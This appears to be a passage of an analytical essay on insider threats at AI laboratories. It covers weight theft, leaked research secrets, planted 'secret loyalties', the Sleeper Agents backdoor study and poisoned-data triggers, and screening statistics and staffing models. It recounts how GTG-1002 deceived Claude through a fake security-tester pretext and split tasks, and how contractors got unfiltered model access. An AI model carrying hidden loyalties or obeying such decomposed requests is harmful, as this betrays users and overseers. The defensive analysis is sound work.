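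The letter is even weaker evidence about whether a few employees have harmful aims. If one employee in 200 did, the other 199 could all sign it in good faith. Evidence about what most staff want helps predict how a laboratory will behave when staff can influence its decisions, but it can't rule out a few exceptions.

### The people nobody has caught

None of the cases above proves that anyone at a laboratory had harmful aims, but people with such aims could work there without being exposed. To use invented numbers, suppose the laboratories employ 10,000 people and one in 200, or 50 people, has harmful aims. Most might never act on those aims, or might act without attracting notice. If each had a 1% chance every year of doing something that exposed them publicly, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing no cases in three years. With only ten such people, the chance would be about 74%. The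 lack of a proven case is therefore evidence for the smaller number, but not strong evidence.

Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories, which could let independent psychologists assess a sample of staff face to face, as Babiak assessed managers. Nobody has published such a study. It would measure traits rather than aims, and the people of most concern would have good reason to avoid taking part. But it would at least show whether callous and domineering people are more common at AI laboratories than elsewhere.

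So far, only the weakest form of the "already inside" reply is well supported. At least one person stole secrets from a company that trains leading AI models, a rival laboratory accuses another person of doing the same, and some people in the field would accept the replacement of humanity. A few psychopaths probably work at the laboratories, as they do at any large employer. The stronger claim, that people who want to hurt or dominate others have already taken jobs there, is plausible but rests on general statistics and on colleagues' opinions of a few famous executives.

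## What could a harmful employee do that an outsider could not?

A job at an AI laboratory makes someone with harmful aims more dangerous only if it lets them do something they couldn't do from outside. The more an outsider can do, the less reason such a person has to apply, and the less expected harm each recruit with harmful aims adds (*h*).

### What outsiders can already do

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a handful of cases. The group needed only accounts to do this, without help from anyone on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Its operators told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the work into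 small pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, though it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and people with political motives. These are only the cases that Anthropic noticed, but they far outnumber the known cases of employees who abused their access to an AI laboratory.

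A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities higher, at six to seven months.

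Suppose getting hired takes a year and downloadable models stay four months behind the best closed ones. Someone who waited out that year instead could download a model as good as the best closed model from eight months after they made the plan. A career in AI research is therefore a very slow way to get a tool for committing fraud or breaking into computers.

The same argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to decide how future models behave or to run the company that owns them. Open-weight models may therefore reduce the number of people with harmful aims who apply to laboratories, but a larger share of those who still apply may be patient and ambitious.

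### Models the public cannot use

Some employees can use stronger models than outsiders can, with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 is public and has more classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has a stronger system, "Model 2", which it has no current plans to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An employee's head start over someone with an open-weight model may therefore be longer than Epoch AI's figure of four months.

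Contractors who were never hired as researchers can sometimes get this kind of access too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, and used it for things outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks. For about two of them, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any model weights or customer data.

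### Copying weights and passing on secrets

An employee who copies a model's weights can use the model permanently, with no filters and nobody watching. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that stolen weights are valuable because the thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that kind costs an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so.

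RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which don't require an employee's help. They put insiders in the same threat category as organised cybercriminals because defending against either takes a similar investment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same scale, on which the criminals in this category can do roughly what ten experienced professionals could do in several months with up to $1 million. An insider usually has far less money and skill but starts with access that the criminals would have to gain.

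Employees can cause a leak without wanting to hurt anyone. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. One of the leaked models belonged to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee at a customer.

A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage, so a laboratory can watch for very large transfers. It can also let staff use the model through software that doesn't let them read or copy the whole file. Research secrets are harder to protect, because a new training method may be short enough to explain in one conversation, and an engineer can memorize a model's basic design.

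Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. An employee who gave a rival eight months' worth of secret improvements like these would, in effect, double the rival's supply of chips. The 20 experts in their study considered human sources the most serious threat, but they worried about careless talk at conferences and parties as well as about traitors. An outsider who asks good questions may learn some of the same secrets, though probably more slowly and in less detail.

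The damage from either kind of theft also depends on how soon others would get the material anyway. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, stolen weights of an ordinary commercial model lose much of their advantage within half a year. Weights that a laboratory has judged too dangerous to release could stay valuable for longer.

### Secret loyalties

An employee who helps train a model can also change what it does for everybody else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most alarming version, "secret loyalties", in which someone builds an AI system that covertly serves one person or a small group. The system behaves normally during testing, so companies, government departments or armed forces adopt it. It then acts for that person or group when the opportunity arises. In their example, military robots pass every security test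 and later carry out a coup.

Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model gains influence over every copy that other people use, whereas a thief gains only the stolen copy. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the model might also build the same loyalty into its successors, so the effects of one act of sabotage could continue after the saboteur leaves the company.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety checks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than serving a person's interests in unfamiliar situations for years. The researchers also controlled the whole training process, whereas an employee would have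 to get the hidden behaviour past colleagues who review code, study training data and test the finished model.

Outsiders can also try to influence training by publishing text that a laboratory might collect. But they don't know which text the laboratory will use or how it will test the trained model, and they can't adjust the attempt if it fails. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security specialists at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about poisoned training data, which could make a model leak research secrets when someone gives it the right trigger.

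### From junior engineer to chief executive

A newly hired engineer can usually use internal models, read a lot of code and ask colleagues about their work. An engineer with harmful aims could pass on research secrets, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or deliberately introduce a fault into software. But someone else normally reviews the code, and the engineer has no say over what the company builds or who gets it.

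The harm an employee could do depends on their access as well as their seniority. An engineer who maintains the computers may have permission to handle the model's weights, and may also look after the logs that would reveal a theft. A researcher who chooses the examples and rewards that shape a model's behaviour may have a better chance of planting a secret loyalty in it than a vice-president of sales.

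Executives can do harm by giving orders. They decide which safety tests the company runs, who sees the results, and which customers or governments get the best models. A chief executive can dismiss or reassign people who object, and doesn't need to steal the model weights because the company already has them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the leaders of AI companies and governments. Seizing a country has usually required thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed only the leader, the leader would no longer need their cooperation. A leader could also keep the most powerful systems for a small circle and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. This argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and on institutions handing over important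 work without keeping control of it, neither of which is certain.

Leaders also attract more scrutiny from directors, investors and journalists than junior engineers do. A board can dismiss a chief executive, though Altman's quick return to OpenAI shows that the dismissal may not last.

For the recruitment risk, *h* depends on how far a recruit is likely to rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruit with harmful aims causes an expected 1 unit of harm as an ordinary employee and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming chief executive. If a harmful chief executive would cause 1,000 units of harm, the chance of promotion adds only 0.1 to *h*. If a harmful chief executive would cause 100,000 units, it adds 10, and most of the danger from an ordinary recruit comes from the small chance that they end up in charge. Someone who starts a laboratory is in charge from the beginning and isn't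 screened by a personnel department, so one founder with harmful aims could matter more than a large number of harmful applicants.

### Background checks, divided access and logs

RAND describes five levels of security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest the most important operations of the most capable governments. Protection against insiders begins at the third level, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only the second.

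Companies can start by checking applicants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include screening new employees at the third level, and something close to a government security clearance at the fifth, which a company might need government help to carry out. A background check can uncover a criminal record or an invented degree. It is unlikely to identify someone who has never acted on their harmful aims, and it can't identify someone who will develop such aims ten years later.

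Dividing access protects a laboratory even if it has hired someone with harmful aims. Suppose one employee in 200 would steal a model's weights if they could, and copying them requires approval from two employees chosen at random. The chance that both would go along with a theft is 1 in 40,000 (200 × 200). In practice, the protection is weaker because a thief may deceive the second person, pressure them or pick a friend. But the thief still has to involve somebody else, who may refuse or report it.

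RAND's experts disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Software that lets people work with a model without copying it would ease the tradeoff between security and access.

AI companies can protect research secrets by telling each team only what it needs to know. At the second of RAND's security levels, this is an informal habit. By the fourth, encryption separates the groups, so a spy in one group can learn only that group's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that planted employees would still be hard to detect. They also acknowledge that the separation can hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Internal AI tools can also undermine the separation. For example, a coding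 assistant with access to everyone's files may reveal one team's secrets to another.

The strictest measures would change ordinary working life. At the fourth level, employees would report some of their relationships and take compulsory holidays, because a fraud that needs constant attention may be discovered while the culprit is away. The fifth level would restrict travel, ban remote work on the most sensitive research and possibly provide living quarters on site. Many talented researchers would probably go elsewhere.

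Logs record who opened or copied which files. They can help investigators after a theft and may deter people who expect to get caught, but only if someone checks them in time. Ding copied files from Google for nearly a year. Whoever controls the logs also has to be trustworthy, which is one reason not to give that job to people who handle the weights.

Colleagues may notice what the software misses, such as a new hire who keeps asking about projects that don't concern them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend procedures for reporting such concerns and protecting those who report them, from the second level onwards. Reporting to management is not much use if the problem is the chief executive, who normally controls security, personnel and the legal department. Complaints have to go to someone independent who has the authority to act on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend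 clear rules against using AI to seize power, audits that look for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the best systems among several parties. Shared access limits a leader who would ignore the rules, because it prevents them from having a monopoly on those systems.

### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats to protect its unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders could not judge from this statement of intent how well the safeguards worked.

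When Anthropic tightened security for its most capable models in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to the weights. It also said that the new standard did not cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request more access. These employees are among the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy.

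Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* begins its analysis of threats with sabotage by the company's own AI models. Some defences against a treacherous model, such as logging and reviewing changes to code, should also work against a treacherous engineer. But according to rud.is's account of the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks activity afterwards instead of blocking it as it happens, still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

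Anthropic's admission of these gaps is more believable than a general assurance because it makes the company look worse. It doesn't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors, which may have the same gaps but not disclose them. Laboratories also have a good reason to keep the details private, since a full description of the monitoring would help an employee avoid it. The public can't tell from these documents which laboratory is hardest for a harmful employee to exploit.

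### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

If harmful employees are so hard to restrain, a test that could identify them before they are hired would be very valuable. American security agencies have long used the polygraph, or lie detector, for a similar purpose. It records bodily responses such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers an agency that tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a more accurate test than polygraph research justifies. The agency can set the test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the innocent employees.

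| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

On the first setting, the test catches eight of the ten spies (80%) and wrongly flags about 1,600 of the other 9,990 people (16%). That is about 200 false alarms for every spy caught, because innocent people far outnumber spies.

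If a share *b* of the people tested are guilty, and the test flags a share *s* of the guilty and a share *f* of the innocent, the chance that a flagged person is guilty is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For a test that is about five times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one, this chance is about 0.5% when *b* is 0.1%. If the police have two suspects and know that one of them is guilty, *b* is 50%, and the chance is about 83%. A test can therefore be useful in a criminal investigation but almost useless for screening a workforce.

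A second test would help, but most people who failed both would still be innocent. If the agency retested everyone who failed, using a test of the same quality, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, between six and seven spies would fail both, along with about 256 innocent people. Someone who failed both would have about a 1 in 41 chance of being a spy. In practice a second test would probably help less, because real tests tend to share some errors. For example, a person who is nervous during the first test may be nervous again during the second.

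The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, and a National Academies news release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), gave the government the same advice. The council thought polygraphs might deter some bad applicants and prompt some guilty people to confess, as long as people believed in them, but warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. People can learn to control the responses the machine measures, and those with a lot to hide have an especially strong reason to practise, as Ana Montes did in Cuba.

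### Tests for dark traits

A laboratory that gave applicants a questionnaire about callousness or manipulation would have the same problem. If, as in the earlier example, 1% of applicants have a dark trait to a high degree and one in ten of those has harmful aims, then 10,000 applicants would include 100 people with the trait and ten with harmful aims, the same number as the council's spies. A test that detected 80% of people with the trait and wrongly flagged 16% of the others would flag 80 people with the trait and 1,584 without it. About eight of these 1,664 people would have harmful aims.

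A perfect test of the trait would do much better, but it would still flag 90 people without harmful aims along with the ten who had them. It would also miss anyone who wanted to hurt or dominate others but had an ordinary personality. Rejecting everyone with a high score might be worthwhile if the laboratory had plenty of equally good applicants, but it would be unfair to most of those rejected and could be illegal in some countries.

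Questionnaires are also easier to cheat than polygraphs. An applicant who enjoys manipulating people can tell that they should deny it, and they don't have to control their pulse while doing so. If half of the people with the trait lied successfully, the test would flag only 40 of them and still wrongly flag 1,584 others. If all ten people with harmful aims lied successfully, it would catch none of them. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that people cannot fake, but employers can't yet buy one. Face-to-face assessments like Babiak's are harder to cheat, but they take far more time and work poorly for recent graduates with few former colleagues to ask.

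Careful assessment makes more sense for a few powerful positions. After criticism of polygraphs, the US Department of Energy cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A laboratory could go further and examine only the 20 or so people who could do the most damage. Even a test that wrongly flagged 16% of innocent people would then produce about three false alarms, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. The chief executive would have to be among the 20, so the board would need to commission the assessment and be willing to act on the result.

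## If some are already inside, does one more matter?

Screening can't keep out everyone with harmful aims, so a laboratory may already employ a few such people when the next one applies. Hiring that person would still add to the risk, just as a sixth burglar would in a town that already has five. One more person adds nothing only if those already there would do all the possible damage anyway.

### What a sixth person adds

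Suppose a laboratory employs *m* people with harmful aims, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in any given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. A newcomer with the same *p* raises that chance by *p*(1 − *p*)^*m*, because they make a difference only if they cause a disaster and nobody else does.

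| Each person's yearly chance | Total risk with five | Total risk with six | Added by the sixth (percentage points) | Compared with what the first added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 0.95 | 95% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 46.9% | 5.9 | 59% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 1.6 | 3% |

If each person with harmful aims has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the sixth adds nearly as much risk as the first. The laboratory would need 693 such people before the next one added only half as much. If each has a 50% chance, the sixth adds only a small fraction of what the first did. So the reply works only if the people already inside are nearly certain to cause a disaster. Even then, the sixth person adds 1.6 percentage points, about 16 times as much as in the 0.1% case, and this seems small only because the total risk is already so high.

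The laboratories' record counts against such a high total. If five people each had a 50% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, the chance of three years without one would be about 1 in 33,000, and the leading laboratories have operated for much longer than that. However, until recently their models were probably too weak for one employee to cause a catastrophe with them. The chance per person could rise as models improve, so the record so far doesn't rule out a high risk later.

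A large number of people can also make a disaster almost certain. Armstrong (2016) gives the example of cooling the planet by pumping sulphates into the stratosphere, which most cities could afford to do. With that many possible actors, he argues, someone would almost certainly do it even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. One more city would then hardly change the odds. If each person with harmful aims at a laboratory had a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, it would take about 300 of them to bring the total yearly chance to 95%.

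Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many people had the means to end it. He points out the extreme case of someone who acquires the means in order to use them. If that person is certain to succeed, nobody else makes any difference. The "already inside" reply would be entirely correct at a laboratory that employed such a person, but only because disaster would already be certain.

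People also differ in how dangerous they are. If the five people inside have a 0.1% chance each and the newcomer has a 5% chance, perhaps because they will handle the model's weights, the newcomer adds almost five percentage points, about ten times the risk from the other five combined.

Small yearly risks accumulate too. Stanford News (2017), in an interview about the book *Insider Threats*, notes that events that are unlikely on any one day become likely over time. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, five people have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one in 20 years, and six have an 11.3% chance.

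These calculations all assume that a second disaster would add nothing to the first. That is reasonable for human extinction but not for most of what a harmful employee could do. If each such employee has a 50% chance of committing a theft in a given year, five of them will commit an average of 2.5 thefts a year and six will commit three. The sixth adds as much as the first unless they all steal the same secrets for the same buyer.

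### Accomplices, the top post and a fixed number of jobs

If people can do harm only in pairs, the first one inside adds no risk and the second creates one possible pair. Five people form ten pairs and six form 15. If each pair has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and we treat the pairs as independent, the sixth person raises the total from about 1.0% to 1.5%. That increase is about five times what the second person added. The people already inside would make the newcomer more dangerous, contrary to the reply.

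Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. But two people with harmful aims may never discover what they have in common, since both have to hide it. They may also want incompatible things. For example, a foreign spy has little reason to help a colleague who wants to run the company.

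Other kinds of harm require the top job. If a laboratory picks its next chief executive at random from 1,000 employees, going from five people with harmful aims to six raises the chance of picking one of them from 0.5% to 0.6%. If they are each ten times as likely as any other employee to get the job, the chance rises from about 4.8% to 5.7%. In both cases, the sixth person adds almost as much to the chance as each of the first five.

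Once someone with harmful aims runs an AI company, another such candidate for the job matters much less, but a helper might matter more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next AI system and begin to use it for their own ends. A chief executive with such a plan would benefit from a recruit willing to go along with it.

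The number of jobs also affects how much harm recruitment can do. Suppose a laboratory fills 1,000 posts from 10,000 applicants, of whom 0.5% have harmful aims. If it can't tell them apart, it hires five of them on average. Talk of AI's power then brings in 1,000 more applicants, of whom 1% have harmful aims. The pool now contains 60 such people among 11,000, and the laboratory hires an average of 5.45. Ten more applicants with harmful aims have raised the expected number hired by less than half a person. When the number of posts is fixed and the laboratory can't tell applicants apart, talk of power raises that number only if it increases the share of applicants with harmful aims, as it might if the self-selection estimated earlier became stronger.

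Laboratories have been growing, though, and growth can also raise the share of employees with harmful aims. After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted nuclear plants to hire more guards. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce, partly because any additional guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this in *How a System Backfires*. The number of infiltrators equals the number of guards multiplied by the chance that each is an infiltrator, and that chance rises if oversight doesn't keep up with hiring. For example, if a laboratory doubled its staff from 1,000 to 2,000 and the share with harmful aims rose from 0.5% to 0.75%, the number of such people would rise from five to 15.

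Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that pressure to hire quickly can weaken background checks, and cited some evidence from interviews with guards that this was happening at American nuclear plants. But he pointed out that a larger staff also allows two people to be present for every critical task. A traitor could be fatal to a force of five guards facing three attackers, but would probably make little difference in a force of 20. How much harm a newcomer with harmful aims can do therefore depends partly on how many honest colleagues could stop them.

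### Who leaves when people persuade researchers to quit

Those honest colleagues may be the first to leave. A commenter on lc's post suggested that if outreach persuaded DeepMind researchers, who took alignment at least a little seriously, to stop working on AGI, Meta researchers who didn't care about alignment might build it instead. More generally, the commenter argued, any campaign will remove the most concerned people and leave AGI to the least concerned, rather than empty the whole field.

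lc replied that the campaign should not persuade people who were really working on alignment to leave. As for the rest, lc didn't think their concern counted for much while they were speeding up AGI. The objection reminded lc of telling Israel not to get Iranian nuclear researchers to quit, because they might be acting as "checks" on more radical colleagues. lc thought it naive to assume that DeepMind researchers were checking anyone when their names appeared on a post announcing more capable AI agents. lc also hoped that some people would become concerned but stay out of inertia, and could then push their employers towards alignment research and better safeguards.

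The comparison with Iran works best for researchers who only make models more capable. A moderate nuclear scientist has little say over whether the government uses the bomb. Employees at AI labs can have more influence, because they review one another's code, run safety tests and can threaten to leave together. But as Altman's return to OpenAI showed, they don't always use that influence to restrain the people in charge.

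Another commenter gave a simpler defence of lc's plan. If you are as pessimistic as the post assumes, it doesn't matter who develops AGI, because almost everyone's version would kill us, so only delay counts. The objection about who quits matters only if you think the builders' motives and care could change the outcome.

Departures by conscientious people could make things worse. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 employees, ten of whom have harmful aims. Two hundred conscientious employees leave, and 2% of their replacements have harmful aims, which brings the number of such people to 14. If each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the total yearly risk rises from about 1.0% to 1.4%.

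Half of the increase comes from who left, and half from the worse pool of replacements. If 200 people had left at random, about two of them would have had harmful aims. Replacements no worse than the existing staff would also have included about two, so the number would have stayed at ten. Because the people who left were all conscientious, those same replacements would raise it to 12. The worse pool adds another two, for a total of 14.

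The loss of witnesses may matter more than the four extra people. Suppose 400 of the original 1,000 employees would report a colleague they suspected, the 200 who left were all among them, and none of the replacements would report anyone. If five random colleagues notice something suspicious, the chance that none of them reports it rises from about 8% to about 33%. With 14 people to watch instead of ten, the expected number of unreported attempts would be nearly six times as high.

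That calculation depends on reports leading to action. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried supervisors or colleagues, but the organisations had ignored the signs. They also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants before his arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. A laboratory that ignores reports from its conscientious employees loses less protection when they leave.

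Recent departures fit the commenters' prediction fairly well. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, estimated later that year that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained. He described those who left as "people sort of individually giving up". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, two months before he was due to receive company shares, and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who had worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced their resignations within days. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has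 since resigned and called for laboratories to run like nuclear plants.

We can't estimate from these reports what share of all leavers are conscientious, because journalists are more likely to cover a resignation that comes with a warning. Two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other in February 2026 without making their reasons clear (CNN, 2026). Some concerned people also stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

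Departures can also change the people who remain. Kokotajlo said that the majority and the company's incentives shape which views seem reasonable to employees, so they naturally conclude that it would be good for humanity if their company won the race. Each concerned person who leaves slightly increases the majority's share of the staff, which may make it harder for the next concerned person to stay or to remain concerned.

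A resignation can also do good beyond its effect on staffing. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. If that attention led to stricter rules for every laboratory, the benefit could outweigh the loss of one careful employee. But later resignations will probably attract less attention than the first, and the laboratory will still lose a careful person each time.

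### Can laboratories replace the people who quit?

Another commenter doubted that quitting would even slow AI down. Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, but the commenter thought AI had an unlimited supply of chips, researchers in neighbouring fields who could retrain, and laboratories that would hire anyone who left DeepMind or OpenAI.

lc replied that the supply of people was the real constraint, because very few had the intelligence to do the most productive work. According to lc, this was why second-tier laboratories were already ten times less effective than DeepMind. Perhaps someone else would have replaced Robert Oppenheimer or John von Neumann if they had left the atomic bomb project, but lc doubted that this would have had no effect on its progress. lc also wanted researchers to leave AGI research altogether, so the number of other laboratories willing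 to hire them was beside the point.

The competition for researchers supports lc's argument. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired three former employees from the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, a rival start-up, according to Fortune (2026). Companies would be unlikely to fight over individuals if anyone with suitable training could do the same work. But the case also shows how easily a person who leaves one laboratory can end up at another, which would not slow the field. Engels did what lc hoped for when he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

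Another part of lc's reply is weaker now than it was in 2022. At the time, lc saw little market demand for AGI research and thought the research depended on executives' enthusiasm, which might fade if enough people left for ethical reasons. Now that AI products are widely used, companies have a strong commercial reason to replace researchers who leave. lc also conceded that delay would probably stop working once everyone knew that AGI was achievable for $1 billion to $10 billion.

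Both objections to lc's plan apply in full only if researchers are easy to replace. That is when quitting is most dangerous and delays research least. If the laboratory in the example fills all 200 posts with equally able people, its research doesn't slow down and it ends up with 14 people with harmful aims. If it fills only half, it has 12 such people and loses the work of 100 researchers. If it fills none, it still has ten, and its research slows down much more.

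If someone with harmful aims turns down a job, another researcher may well train the same model, but probably won't plant a secret loyalty in it. So even if laboratories could replace any researcher immediately, keeping out one person with harmful aims would still prevent whatever damage that person would have done.

### Which numbers are guesses

Nobody knows how many people with harmful aims work at the laboratories, how likely each is to cause a disaster, or how many of the people who replace conscientious staff have such aims. Different assumptions give very different estimates of the total risk. Five people who each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a disaster produce a total yearly risk of 0.05%, while 50 people with a 1% chance each produce a risk of about 39%. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses Sotos's formula to show the same problem. If 180,000 people each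 had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of releasing a plague that ended civilisation, its median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people, it would be 251 years.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the inputs. Sagan assumed that each additional guard would reduce every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which made a force of six useless. Bunn changed this to 15% of the remaining effectiveness, and a force of six was no longer useless. At a laboratory, it makes a similar difference whether the formula assumes that people act alone or in pairs. Sagan later said the exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats, according to a transcript from CISAC (2017), a Stanford research centre.

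Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to get the missing data. Ten years without one would rule out a yearly risk above about 26%, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, but couldn't distinguish 10% from 0.1%. The cryptographer Martin Hellman faced the same difficulty with nuclear war, which had not happened in 66 years of deterrence. He compared each year to a coin toss and suggested treating it as a warning if the coin teetered before landing on the safe side. For a laboratory, the equivalent would be a record of foiled attempts at theft and sabotage, preferably pooled across several companies.

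Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to defeat a nuclear plant's guards. A laboratory could similarly ask trusted employees to try to copy a model's weights or slip a hidden behaviour into its training, and count how often colleagues noticed and reported the attempts. This would help estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, but not how many employees would make one. Repeating the exercise with pairs of employees would show how much an accomplice helps.

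To study departures, laboratories could record why people left, what they had worked on and where they went, and compare those who left with their replacements. Even if laboratories knew every replacement's aims, they might not be able to tell whether the pool had become worse. If 1% of the pool had harmful aims, a group of 200 replacements would include two such people on average, but by chance it would include four or more about one time in seven.

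## How much should this weigh in choosing where to work?

The risk that AI research attracts people with harmful aims could be a reason to accept a job at an AI laboratory or to refuse it. Someone who accepts fills a post that might otherwise go to a person with harmful aims, and they might notice and report a theft. But their work also helps whoever controls the laboratory. If they do exciting research, or their job is to make research sound exciting, they may also attract other people to the field, some of whom could have harmful aims.

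How much good someone does by taking a job ahead of a candidate with harmful aims depends partly on what that candidate does instead. A person who wants power over AI and is turned down for one job will probably apply for another, perhaps at a competitor. If half of such people find a similar job, accepting the offer prevents, on average, only half the harm. If the laboratory would have hired both candidates, or left the post empty, accepting prevents none of it.

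Most known spies decided to spy only after they joined, so you might also develop harmful aims after taking the job. Taking it therefore reduces the risk only by the difference between your chance of having or developing such aims and the next candidate's. If the next candidate's chance is 1% and yours is 0.2%, taking the job lowers the chance that a harmful person fills it by 0.8 percentage points.

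### What career advisers weigh

In 2022 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities. Its *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 answers it received and identifies the experts only by number. None of the 11 mentions that the job might otherwise go to someone with harmful aims, or that excitement about AI might attract such people. Expert 6 mentions misuse once, in passing, as a risk that people generally consider less of a threat to humanity's survival.

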